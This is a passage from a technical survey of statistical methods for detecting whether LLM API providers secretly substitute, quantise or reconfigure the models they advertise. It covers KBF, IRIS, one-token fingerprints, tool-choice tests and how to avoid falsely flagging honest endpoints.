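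Finding border inputs seems to depend as much on how a provider runs a model as on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search found 23 at Nebius in about 700 calls and 2 at Friendli in 6,000. It found none in 6,000 calls at Cerebras or SambaNova, which both build their own chips. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found 50 on Anthropic's own endpoint in under 5,000 calls and none on Amazon's in about 15,000. So an auditor who finds no border inputs at one provider can't conclude that the model has none at others.

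Border inputs carry over only weakly from one provider to another. If a prompt is a border input at one provider, its odds of being a border input at another provider of the same model are 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. Between different models, the odds ratio is 1.07, which is almost no relation. Border inputs found at one provider are therefore a reasonable place to start searching at another, but their failure to carry over is not evidence that the second provider is serving a different model.

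B3IT can't run where the provider hides the reasoning, as Amazon does for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Where the reasoning is visible, Chauvin and colleagues paid for it, but this added only three endpoints to the total. The whole reasoning text arrives with the reply, so an auditor could look for differences later in that text at no extra charge. One open model, OLMo 2 7B, began every answer with the same token, so Chauvin and colleagues requested two tokens and used the second.

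Raising the temperature slightly above 0 makes border inputs easier to find but less sensitive to change, because more of them are not close ties. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes it as an unsolved puzzle that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0. One possible reason is that the software settles exact ties the same way every time at 0, but chooses between the tied tokens at random just above 0.

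## Using prompts that different models answer differently

Border inputs are sensitive to any change at an endpoint, so they can't show whether a different model has replaced the claimed one. That requires prompts that every copy of the claimed model answers similarly and that other models answer differently. KBF searches for such prompts separately for each claimed model. IRIS sends every model the same few prompts and uses a classifier to tell the answers apart. The choice between these methods mostly affects enrolment, the work an auditor does before the first audit.

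### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Any large model gives 100 °C as the boiling point of water, so that question can't distinguish two models. If the compound is obscure enough, even a single model gives a different number each time. Some facts fall between these extremes, where one model gives the same number every time and other models often give a different one. Fang and colleagues call this zone the knowledge boundary, and KBF takes its questions from it. The repeated number doesn't have to be correct, because the audit only checks whether the endpoint agrees with the reference.

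In a test of four models, a model matched its own recorded answers to boundary questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other three matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the answers, so these questions do little to distinguish the models. On the most obscure facts, a model matched its own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

The auditor has the reference model propose names with numerical values in each of 15 domains, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and drug half-lives. A script turns each pair into a candidate question, which is a short sentence with a blank. One of GPT-5.4's questions asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, with a stored answer of 126 °C. Each domain has its own tolerance. A boiling point may differ by 3 degrees and a half-life by 10%, but a chromosome count has to match exactly.

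Two filters then remove most of the weak candidate questions. First, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers each question, and the auditor drops any question where its answer agrees with the reference model's. The reference model then answers each remaining question once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7, and the auditor keeps only the questions for which all three answers agree.

Both filters improve detection. In audits of 200 questions with GPT-5.4 as the claimed model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the substitute, KBF flagged 99 of 100 question sets with the stability filter and 49 without it. With Sonnet 4.6 as the claimed model and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the substitute, removing the cheap-model filter cut the number of flagged sets from 95 to 38. The choice of cheap model can also affect detection. When GPT-5.4 replaced Sonnet 4.6, KBF detected the substitution in none of ten attempts with Llama-3.1-8B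 as the filter, but in all ten with either Qwen3.5-9B or Microsoft's Phi-4.

### From disagreements to a verdict

Even after this filtering, the reference sometimes gives answers that differ from its stored ones. The auditor therefore asks it every question again at temperature 0 and counts the disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%.

The true rate could be higher than 1.3%. An honest endpoint with a true rate of 3% would still produce 3 or fewer disagreements in 9% of such checks. But a test that assumed 1.3% would flag any endpoint with 7 or more disagreements, so it would wrongly flag that honest endpoint about half the time.

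KBF uses the Clopper–Pearson bound instead. This is the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count, and the auditor finds it by solving

P(X ≤ k) = 1%, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

for p₀. Here k is the number of disagreements and n is the number of questions. For 3 in 224, p₀ is 4.4%. If the true rate were any higher, a count as low as 3 would occur less than 1% of the time.

The auditor then sends the same questions to the endpoint and applies a binomial test. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many disagreements as the endpoint produced if its true rate were 4.4%. Fifteen disagreements in 224 give a p-value of 7.3% and sixteen give 4.1%, so the auditor flags the endpoint at 16 or more, a rate of about 7%. Among the resellers of Sonnet 4.6 that Fang and colleagues audited, one had 12 disagreements (5.4%) and passed. Another had 30 (13.4%), for a p-value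 below one in ten million.

The allowance protects honest endpoints, but it makes the test less sensitive when the reference model's answers are inconsistent or the question set is small. Only 109 questions were kept for GPT-4.1-nano, and it answered 7.3% of them inconsistently, so its p₀ was 15.3%. An endpoint advertised as GPT-4.1-nano can get nearly a fifth of the answers wrong and still pass.

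The test also treats the answers as independent, although KBF sends up to ten questions in one call. If the reply skips a line, several answers may shift together. The software tries to realign such replies and repeats the call if it can't. It excludes answers that it can't read or that fall outside a plausible range, so if a substitute model declined to answer obscure questions, the auditor would have less evidence and the refusals wouldn't count as differences.

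### What KBF catches and misses

The main experiment used 16 commercial models in three price tiers, and each model was used in turn as the claimed one. Fang and colleagues counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the same tier or a cheaper one. KBF flagged all 155 of these substitutions, including the 12 within a single model family, and raised no false alarms in 16 retests of the reference models. Those retests alone are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Another 28 retests in September 2026, on newly built question sets, also produced no false alarms, which lowers that upper limit to about 7%.

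KBF is much weaker at detecting a substitute that is better than the claimed model. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions by a model in a higher tier, and GPT-4.1-nano was the claimed model in ten of the misses. A stronger model tends to answer correctly the questions that a weak model gets right, so the two often agree. Flagship models disagreed with GPT-4.1-nano's stored answers only 17% to 21% of the time, while GPT-4.1-nano disagreed with flagship models' answers 72% to 79% of the time. A missed upgrade might matter to a developer who needs consistent behaviour, though few customers will complain about one.

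The method can barely detect compression. It flagged none of nine endpoints from other providers that served GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, some with 4-bit weights, because quantisation changed too few answers. McNemar's test, a more sensitive comparison of the reference's and the endpoint's results question by question, distinguished four of the nine from the reference. Two of those four were advertised with 4-bit weights and two with 8-bit weights, so advertised precision alone doesn't show which endpoints will differ from the reference.

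Question sets can also become outdated. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 references after about six months, 10 were still consistent with their original answers. The self-disagreement rate of the eleventh, GLM-5, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5% of questions, so its question set needed replacing.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the most expensive models in the September tests, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. Its 538 questions take at least 54 calls. Most customers don't send ten numbered blanks about chemistry and astronomy in one message, so a relay might learn to recognise them. KBF worked just as well in a small test with the questions reworded as plain English and sent one at a time, detecting all ten substitutions and flagging none of the five honest endpoints.

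### KBF when only some calls go elsewhere

Each call holds ten questions, so a relay that diverts a fraction of calls to another model diverts questions in groups of ten. Sonnet 4.6's 224 questions take roughly 23 calls, so an auditor observes only about 23 routing decisions. KBF therefore has a separate test for partial substitution that treats each group of questions as one observation.

The auditor sends every group to the relay twice and compares both replies with a fresh reply from the reference. A relay reply scores +1 if it has more mismatches than the reference's, −1 if it has fewer and 0 if they are equal, and the scores are summed across groups. For example, if the reference's reply has no mismatches in a group and the relay's replies have 10% and 40%, the group adds 2 to the total. If the relay is honest, each of the three replies is equally likely to be the reference's, and treating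 each in turn as the reference's would give 2, 0 or −2. Relabelling the replies at random in every group, many times over, shows how large a total would arise by chance.

Fang and colleagues used archived replies from eight pairs of models to simulate a relay that diverts some calls to a substitute. Two rounds of questions reached 95% power at substitution rates of 22% to 55% when the substitute was in the same class as the claimed model, and 15% to 34% when it was a cheap model. A single round required much higher rates, such as 75% when GLM-5 replaced Sonnet 4.6. An audit of this size will usually miss a relay that diverts one call in ten. Sending the questions one at a time should help because each would test a separate routing decision, but the auditor would pay for the surrounding instructions with every question.

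KBF estimates ε as in the earlier yes-or-no example, but uses mismatch rates instead of the share of noes. If the mismatch rate is 11% for the relay, 2% for the reference and 47% for the substitute, the estimate is (11 − 2)/(47 − 2), or 20%. If the auditor knows only that the substitute is one of several models with mismatch rates from 32% to 62%, the estimate can be anywhere from 15% to 30%. If the real substitute is not among those models, ε may fall outside this range.

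### The bias in "random" strings

IRIS asks models for random output. No language model's replies are truly random, and each model is biased in its own way. Zhang and colleagues use six prompts, which ask for outputs such as one digit, a number from a range, eight digits or sixteen bits. The prompts don't refer to the claimed model, so the same six work for every audit.

Suppose a model returns 0110100110010110. It has eight zeros and eight ones, as a fair coin would produce on average. But the digits differ in 10 of its 15 neighbouring pairs, compared with an average of 7.5 for a fair coin, and no digit appears more than twice in a row. A fair coin produces runs this short only 5% of the time, so a model that does so in most replies has a recognisable pattern.

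IRIS turns every reply into 179 numbers. One hundred of them record how often each digit follows each other digit. Others measure the frequency of each symbol, the lengths of runs, the balance between the two halves of the string and how well a compression program can shrink it. Some describe the reply's length and format. Zhang and colleagues leave those out when they claim to have detected a substitution, because a relay may wrap the same model's answer in different text. That leaves 144 numbers.

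These numbers go into a random forest, a classifier made of 300 decision trees. The auditor trains it on labelled replies from the claimed model and the likely substitutes. For a new reply, it returns an estimated probability for each enrolled model, and the score is

s(y) = −ln P(claimed model | y)

where y is the reply. If the forest gives the claimed model a probability of 60%, the score is 0.51. At 2% it is 3.9.

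An auditor who suspects full substitution averages the scores and compares the average with those of honest batches. To name the model, the auditor adds up each candidate's log probabilities over all replies and picks the candidate with the highest total. On 17 commercial models, this method correctly identified the model for 68% of single replies to the eight-digit prompt and 98% of batches of 32.

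Under partial substitution, the claimed model's replies would pull the average score back towards normal, so IRIS instead uses the same score to count atypical replies. If 5% of the reference's replies are atypical, an honest endpoint would produce 10 or more atypical replies in 80 calls only 0.7% of the time.

IRIS estimates ε from this count the same way KBF estimates it from mismatches. If 20 of 80 replies (25%) are atypical, and the rates for the reference and the substitute are 5% and 70%, the estimate is (25 − 5)/(70 − 5), or 31%. If the substitute is unknown, assuming that all its replies are atypical gives a lower bound of (25 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 21%. To guess which model is responsible, IRIS finds the mixture of enrolled models whose average probabilities best match those of the endpoint's replies. It doesn't name a model if the replies aren't similar enough to those of any enrolled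 model.

A small pilot sets the number of calls before the auditor contacts the endpoint.

### IRIS on 17 commercial models

Zhang and colleagues built artificial mixtures from real replies of 17 models on OpenRouter, which gave 272 ordered pairs of claimed model and substitute. Their main results cover the 218 separable pairs, in which the substitute's rate of atypical responses exceeded the claimed model's by at least 15 percentage points. Each audit used 80 calls. For the unknown-substitute columns, they repeated the experiment without the substitute in the training data, which left 198 separable pairs.

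| Substitution rate | Power, known substitute | Average estimate of ε | Power, unknown substitute | Average lower bound, unknown substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 32% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 61% | 14% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% | 78% | 20% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 91% | 34% |

Auditors can detect a substitute model almost as well when they haven't seen it before, which is the most useful result here for an auditor who doesn't know what a relay might be running. Identifying the substitute is harder. When replies came from a model outside its library, IRIS recognised this only 19% of the time.

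The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but varied widely between pairs. It was zero for half of them, above 5% for about 8%, and 56% for the worst. The high rates came mainly from 22 pairs in which a short calibration run of the reference contained no atypical responses, so the test set the expected rate for honest endpoints to zero. A stricter test that allowed for this cut the average to 0.65% and the worst to 39%, but lowered power at a 30% rate from 0.85 to 0.78. It's worth collecting a larger calibration sample before accusing anyone.

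After averaging over many simulated audits, the estimates of ε were off by about 0.04 for a typical pair. A single audit is less precise. In the example with 20 atypical replies out of 80, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone, so a result of 31% is compatible with a true rate of 20%. Sticky routing makes this worse. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a relay that switched models in blocks of about 16 calls, the 95% interval contained the true rate in only 35% of audits.

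The 54 excluded pairs were mostly close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3 or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, or involved a claimed model whose random strings were unremarkable. Five claimed models account for 48 of them. An auditor can therefore find out whether IRIS is likely to work for a given model before paying to query the endpoint, and for some popular models it won't.

IRIS also rarely detects a small change in temperature. An endpoint that served the same model at a slightly different temperature looked like one with a 4% substitution rate, and the test flagged it 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength, since they don't count a changed temperature as fraud. They explain it by showing mathematically that if the logits stay the same, the evidence per call grows only with the square of the change in 1/T, where T is the temperature. The test was triggered 60% of the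 time by a drop to temperature 0, and 61% of the time by a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort. IRIS also loses most of its value at temperature 0, because the endpoint keeps repeating one string and further calls add no evidence.

IRIS detects compression more easily. With sixteen-bit strings, 35% of replies from a 4-bit copy of the smallest Qwen3 model were atypical of the 16-bit original, as was every reply from a 4-bit copy of the 4-billion-parameter model. But IRIS also separated 14 of 15 pairs of providers that sold the same open model, including two providers that both advertised 8-bit weights. An auditor therefore can't tell from a positive result whether a provider is serving a different model or the same model on different software.

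### One word per call

*One Token Is Enough* shows that an auditor can tell models apart without a classifier, using prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour, a city or a coin flip. It uses ten such tasks in four languages, and each of the 40 combinations is usually repeated 30 times at temperature 1. When prompted in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53.

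The fingerprint of a model is the set of 40 answer distributions. To compare two fingerprints, the auditor averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the combinations:

D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where p and q are the two distributions and H is entropy in bits. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that share no answer. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half, D is 0.81 − 0 − 0.5, or 0.31. Across the 165 models in the study, the median was 0.075 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 for two different models.

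The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where an auditor rejects genuine models as often as they accept substitutes. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations and 15 answers each, or about 120 calls. An auditor who checked 30 honest endpoints at the 7.3% threshold would expect about two false accusations, so this method works better as a first screen than as a final judgment. A looser threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more substitutes.

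Even that figure overstates performance, because both halves of a genuine model's answers came from the same collection run. AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different provider than the answers being checked. In 10 of 34 cases, answers from two providers of the same model were farther apart than those from the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The study also excludes models that always reason before answering, including Claude Fable 5.2. Answers given after reasoning come from a different process, and nobody has shown that they carry the same fingerprint.

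Related models often get similar results on this test. When a script assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, it was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. This similarity is good evidence of shared ancestry, but it also makes models in the same family hard to tell apart.

FLIPS (Richardeau and colleagues, 2026) works on a similar principle. It prompts a model for sequences of random-looking bits, computes statistics on them from the US standards agency NIST's tests for random-number generators, and trains a classifier to recognise particular deployments. It identifies a deployment but cannot estimate what share of requests went elsewhere.

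### Standard questions and tool choices

LLMmap sends a model eight fixed questions, chosen because models phrase their answers differently. A trained network turns the replies into a list of numbers, and LLMmap returns the model in its library whose list is closest. The original library covered 42 model versions. An auditor can add a new model by recording its replies, without retraining the network.

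LLMmap returns the name of the closest match in its library, without a p-value, even when the library doesn't contain the real model. It also gives no estimate of how often it would misidentify an honest endpoint or detect a relay that uses the substitute for only a few requests. Because its eight questions are public, a relay could evade detection by sending only those to the genuine model. An auditor should treat LLMmap's answer as a lead and follow up with a test that has a known false-alarm rate.

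*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools a model chooses. A tool is a function in the customer's program, such as one that sends an email, which the model calls by returning a structured request with the tool's name. The prompts list several tools that do the same job, such as three for creating a calendar entry, in random order and with equally detailed descriptions. Models tend to favour particular tools, and the preference seems to come from their training.

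An audit uses 20 such prompts, each sent 50 times to the endpoint and 50 times to the reference. The statistic adds up the squared differences in how often the endpoint and the reference chose each tool. If the reference picks three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the endpoint picks them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, the prompt contributes 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08. A permutation test, which shuffles replies only within the same prompt, gives the threshold for the statistic.

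In tests on 36 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues detected all 630 possible swaps and never flagged a model compared with itself. They also made no errors on nine OpenAI models. Most hidden system prompts did not disrupt the test. Adding system prompts of three lengths to five unchanged models caused 1 false alarm in 15 tests (7%), when Gemma-3-1B changed the format of its tool calls in response to the longest prompt.

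The full test takes 1,000 calls to the endpoint. It detected 94% of the 630 swaps with 200 calls, and 66% with 100 calls (20 prompts sent 5 times each). Even with 1,000 calls, partial substitution is a serious weakness. A provider could replace GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini for 60% of requests and still pass, or GPT-4o with its mini version for 50%. As with MET, halving the share of substitute replies cuts the signal to about a quarter. The method also doesn't work if the customer's endpoint doesn't support tools.

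### What enrolment costs

| Method | Models to enrol | Enrolment per model | Calls to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | The claimed model | A new question set, usually 150 to 560 questions after filtering | About one per ten questions |
| IRIS | The claimed model and likely substitutes | 600 replies in the 17-model study | 80 in the 17-model study |
| *One Token Is Enough* | The claimed model, plus others to set the threshold | Up to 30 answers to each of 40 prompts | 120 to 600 |
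| AgentProv | The claimed model | 1,000 tool choices | 1,000 |

Fang and colleagues paid $7.07 to enrol six flagship models. Enrolling Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.06, roughly nine times the $0.24 price of one audit of that model. This expense is easier to justify for auditing many resellers of the same model than for a single check. The study of one-word answers spent $0.21 per model, partly because each reply was short.

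The number of replies IRIS needs depends on how many models the auditor wants to cover. Its library of 17 models took 10,200 replies to build and can be used to audit any of them. Adding another model requires 600 more replies and retraining the classifier. A customer who buys only one model benefits little from this reuse, because most of the library covers models they don't use.

Reusable prompts lose some of their advantage if a relay learns to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter that caught all 13 plain requests for random strings and three of four disguised ones. An auditor can hide the request better by, for example, asking for the bits inside a line of a device log, and the models remain easy to tell apart. But a classifier trained on the plain wording identified the right model for only 40% to 74% of batches of eight disguised replies, so the auditor should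 enrol every model again with the new wording. If a relay learns to recognise the questions KBF uses for a model, the auditor has to replace the questions for only that model.

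## Keeping honest endpoints from being flagged

A p-value threshold controls false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by real differences unrelated to model substitution.

### What honest providers do differently

Some differences between an honest endpoint and the reference come from sampling settings. The provider's default temperature applies when the customer doesn't set one, and some endpoints ignore the one the customer sets. An endpoint that excludes unlikely tokens also gives more predictable replies than a reference that allows every token.

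A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, so a penalty of 1.5 divides such a token's odds by about 4.5 at temperature 1. A repetition penalty divides the logit instead. Even a value of 1.1 lowers a logit of 20 to 18.2, which divides the odds by about 6. Longer replies contain more tokens to penalise, so these settings should affect them more.

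Other differences are in the input. A default system prompt can change every reply, and so can the template that wraps the customer's message. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found no provider using the dated Llama 3.1 template, but Together AI had switched to it by October. A reference that matched this provider in August would have been wrong two months later, even if the model had not changed.

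### The effect of serving software

Serving software, the program that loads a model and generates its replies, can matter as much as the settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular serving programs with Hugging Face's transformers library. They changed only the software, using the same 16-bit weights, prompts and type of graphics chip, at temperature 0 and one request at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

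| Model | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |

The largest gaps came from hidden defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and it applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. Removing the marker raised Llama's score by 8.3 points, and removing the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's by 11.7. LMDeploy added the same marker for the DeepSeek model, and removing it closed nearly the whole gap. Qwen3 4B doesn't use the marker, which helps explain why its scores hardly changed.

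Smaller differences remained after these corrections. For example, reusing earlier computation for repeated text changes the order in which numbers are added. Switching off this reuse in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Such effects raised some scores and lowered others, and no program was consistently better than the others.

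Accuracy understates how much the text changes. For the DeepSeek model, Ollama and the reference gave different final answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, although the score fell by only 17 points. But these comparisons used temperature 0, where one changed token can alter everything after it. Before the texts diverged, the logprobs of most programs were within about 0.01 of the reference's, which changes a probability by about 1%. MET and RUT would probably miss a shift that small in a few hundred sampled replies, but a hidden penalty or an extra marker could trigger either. LT and B3IT are designed to be more sensitive, so a routine software upgrade might trigger them.

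Pape and colleagues tested software on their own machines, not commercial endpoints, and their models had at most 30 billion parameters. Still, the auditor's local copy has its own defaults, and an auditor who builds a reference on Ollama without changing them could flag many honest providers. It is safer to set every penalty explicitly, check the exact tokens that reach the model, and use the software the provider is most likely to run.

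### How small differences mislead a test

The Hugging Face endpoint that left out a leading space shows how easily an honest endpoint can be flagged. Even after Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MET flagged the endpoint in 21.1% of trials. The missing space had not affected RUT, which scores tokens, but RUT flagged the endpoint in 18.8% of trials.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often two tests, MET and RUT, flagged an identical model by running the same weights on two types of Nvidia chip, an A6000 and an A100. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, MET flagged a difference in 14.2% of trials for a Llama model, 13.8% for Mistral and 8.4% for Gemma. RUT's rates for the same models were 9.4%, 5.8% and 6.0%. Each rate comes from 500 trials, so chance alone would rarely lift a true 5% above 7%. The chips may not be the only cause of the rates above 7%, because the comparison had no control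 with two batches from the same chip. But an auditor who relies on a 5% threshold and a reference from different hardware could make nearly three times as many false accusations as planned.

Zhu and colleagues flagged an endpoint as different only if more than half of the trials rejected it, so they counted all three models as unchanged. Gao and colleagues similarly repeated each test on ten samples at a 1% level and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. If an honest endpoint fails a single test 14% of the time and the tests are independent, it fails five or more of ten only 0.7% of the time. These rules keep honest endpoints from being flagged for small differences that a test detects only occasionally. They don't help with a missing space, which causes a rejection every time. Testing ten fresh samples also takes ten times as many queries as testing one.

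### Testing against a list of honest configurations

A composite null handles known differences by listing the configurations that count as honest. Gao and colleagues listed only 32-bit and 16-bit weights. They compared each Llama endpoint with a reference at each precision and flagged it only if both p-values were below the limit. If the endpoint runs at one of those precisions, the p-value against that reference is below a 1% limit at most 1% of the time, so both p-values are below it at most 1% of the time. This argument works for a list of any length.

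*API-TAIL* extends the idea to 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the length of the replies:

| Type of configuration | Qwen, short | Qwen, long | Gemma, short | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, two random seeds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other temperatures and cut-offs for unlikely tokens | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Settings published with the model | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Default system prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
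| 8-bit or 4-bit weights | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalties on repeated words | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 16 | 18 |

The auditor generates replies from the local copy under each configuration, using prompts that the real audit won't use. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits by drawing batches from these replies and running the full procedure on each, including the temperature fit. The threshold for that configuration is the 95th percentile of the number of atypical replies per batch. The auditor uses the highest of these thresholds for the real audit, because the provider could be using any of these configurations.

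By construction, the false-alarm rate is at most about 5% for every listed configuration. Real providers may use unlisted configurations, so *API-TAIL* also ran the test on replies from commercial endpoints.

### False alarms on real endpoints

Among the 26 endpoints that *API-TAIL* classed as clearly honest, the highest false-alarm rate with 200 calls was 6.9%, for one provider's long Gemma replies. This was within the 10% the paper allowed. The highest rate was 3.5% for short Qwen replies and at most 0.3% in the other two settings. For 23 of the 26 endpoints, the rate was below 1% for both reply lengths. The test is stricter than it needs to be for most providers because the most unusual configuration on the list sets the threshold.

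Nobody independently verified that these 26 endpoints were honest. If one had been diverting a few requests to a close relative of the claimed model, its low rate would have reflected a missed detection.

When the list left out the five penalty configurations, the test flagged the official endpoint of Qwen's developer in 26.9% of short-reply audits, compared with at most 3.5% when they were included. The researchers had included penalties because an earlier study of theirs found that this endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. An auditor testing an unfamiliar provider won't have that information.

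Putting one system prompt on the list doesn't cover system prompts in general. One Qwen provider documents that it adds its own prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even though the list included the default system prompt. Different system prompts change the replies in different ways, so the auditor would need to add that provider's prompt, or one much like it, to the list.

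How often the test flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights depended on the model. It flagged each of the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints in at most 0.3% of audits. For long replies, it flagged the five 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2.3% to 52.5% of audits. Four of those five also ignored the temperature setting, and the one flagged most often added a system prompt as well. The test flagged the fifth, which had no listed peculiarity besides its 4-bit weights, in 13.5% of audits.

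### Calibrating on the reference's own variation

KBF needs no list of configurations. Its allowance for disagreements covers only the ordinary inconsistency of one reference under one configuration, so to avoid flagging honest endpoints that use other configurations, it has to rely on questions whose answers stay stable across them.

Fang and colleagues checked this on five models with six set-ups that a relay might use. The set-ups combined role prompts, such as customer support or medical triage, with temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and two also added retrieved documents. The audited model was always the claimed one, so every flag was a false alarm. The table also shows the results of a separate test that compared each of 16 models with itself, without these changes.

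| Method | Flags in the 16-model test | Flags across six set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 |
| MET | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 |

MET's 29 flags are unsurprising, because MET needs a reference with the same set-up as the endpoint, and hidden prompts make that impossible to guarantee. KBF raised no flags in 30 trials, which is encouraging, but if the trials were independent, a method with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would do the same about 5% of the time.

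KBF also flagged honest endpoints in some more extreme tests. A system prompt that asked for approximate answers caused a false alarm for Kimi K2, which disagreed with 20% of its stored answers. GPT-4.1-nano, which has a small question set and is already inconsistent, was falsely flagged at temperature 1. In a wider test of 16 models under five other set-ups, the only two false alarms in 80 trials came from GLM-4.7-Flash, whose reference had contradicted 16% of its stored answers. Auditors can measure this inconsistency before contacting the endpoint, which gives them some warning of where KBF is unreliable.

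### Deciding what counts as honest

Researchers disagree about whether a test should flag hidden system prompts. Zhu and colleagues put prompts that bypass safety rules before users' questions and counted it as a success when RUT detected them. Its power, averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, was 86% to 90%. In Fang and colleagues' study, a test that flagged a customer-support prompt was counted as making an error. Both choices are reasonable, but a text-based test can catch harmful prompts and ignore harmless ones only if the auditor has decided in advance which are which.

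Whether an endpoint serving 4-bit weights counts as honest is just as unsettled. *API-TAIL* includes 4-bit copies in the list that sets its threshold, yet leaves 4-bit endpoints out of its main false-alarm figure. If the Gemma endpoint with a rate of 13.5% counted as honest, the method would exceed its own 10% limit. Disclosure by providers would settle many such cases, but only two of the nine providers that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024 disclosed optimisations that could change the replies.

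A longer list of settings protects more providers but makes substitution harder to detect. Suppose that an endpoint with ordinary settings gives atypical replies 1% of the time, and that a legitimate repetition penalty raises this to 3%. If the list contains only ordinary settings, the auditor flags an endpoint that gives more than 5 atypical replies in 200 calls. In 56% of audits, this threshold would wrongly flag a provider that uses the penalty. Adding the penalty to the list raises the threshold to 10 and cuts the false-flag rate for that provider to 4%.

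If another provider used ordinary settings but sent 10% of requests to a substitute whose replies were atypical 40% of the time, the auditor would detect this in 93% of audits with the short list and in 39% with the longer one. More calls would recover the lost power at this substitution rate, but not at a rate of 5%. The endpoint would then give atypical replies 2.95% of the time, which is less than the 3% that the auditor accepts as honest with the longer list, so the auditor would flag it in fewer than 5% of audits however many calls it made.

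Allowing for honest variation reduces detection little when substitutes differ greatly from the claimed model. Fang and colleagues replaced KBF's usual allowance with a fixed margin above the reference's own disagreement rate. With a margin of 1 point, KBF detected all 155 full substitutions but raised 2 false alarms in 16 retests. With margins of 4 to 6 points, it detected all 155 with no false alarms. At 10 points, detection fell to 93.5%. An auditor looking for full replacement by a different model can therefore use a broad definition of honesty. For partial substitution by a close relative, it may be better to ask the provider for its temperature, penalties, precision and system prompt, and to count only those settings as honest.

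## Results of direct comparisons

In six studies, five research teams compared their own audits with rival ones, and each team's method performed better. The results don't combine into a single ranking, partly because the teams used different definitions of an equal budget for each test.

### What an equal budget leaves open

An audit uses calls to the endpoint, tokens, money, reference replies and local computing. Two tests can use the same amount of one of these and differ a thousandfold in another. In their 2025 comparison, Chauvin and colleagues took 10 replies from each side for LT and 250 for MET, so MET used 25 times as many calls. Each LT call also sent only one or two tokens and returned one, while the average MET call sent 58 and returned 40. At the study's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one audit's calls to the endpoint cost about 16 cents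 for MET and a sixtieth of a cent for LT.

Tests that make the same number of calls can also need very different numbers of reference replies. When Zhu and colleagues gave RUT and MET 100 calls each, RUT also needed 10,000 replies from a local copy of the model, while MET needed 100. This difference hardly matters to an auditor with a suitable graphics chip, but it would matter a great deal to one who had to buy the reference replies from the developer.

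A monitor that sends one call an hour costs little but takes ten hours to collect ten replies after a change. Sending ten calls every hour costs ten times as much but can detect the change within the hour.

Tests can be compared fairly only at equal false-alarm rates, since a test that flags everything detects every substitution. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and three of the six studies use it to compare tests.

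### Small changes to one model

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of slight alterations, to compare tests that look for changes over time. It consists of 58 altered copies of one open model. Some are fine-tuned on 1 to 512 real conversations, either by adjusting all the weights or with LoRA. Others have between about one in a thousand and all of their weights removed. The rest have random noise added to every weight. The size of the alteration doubles from one level to the next, so the benchmark can show the smallest change each test detects.

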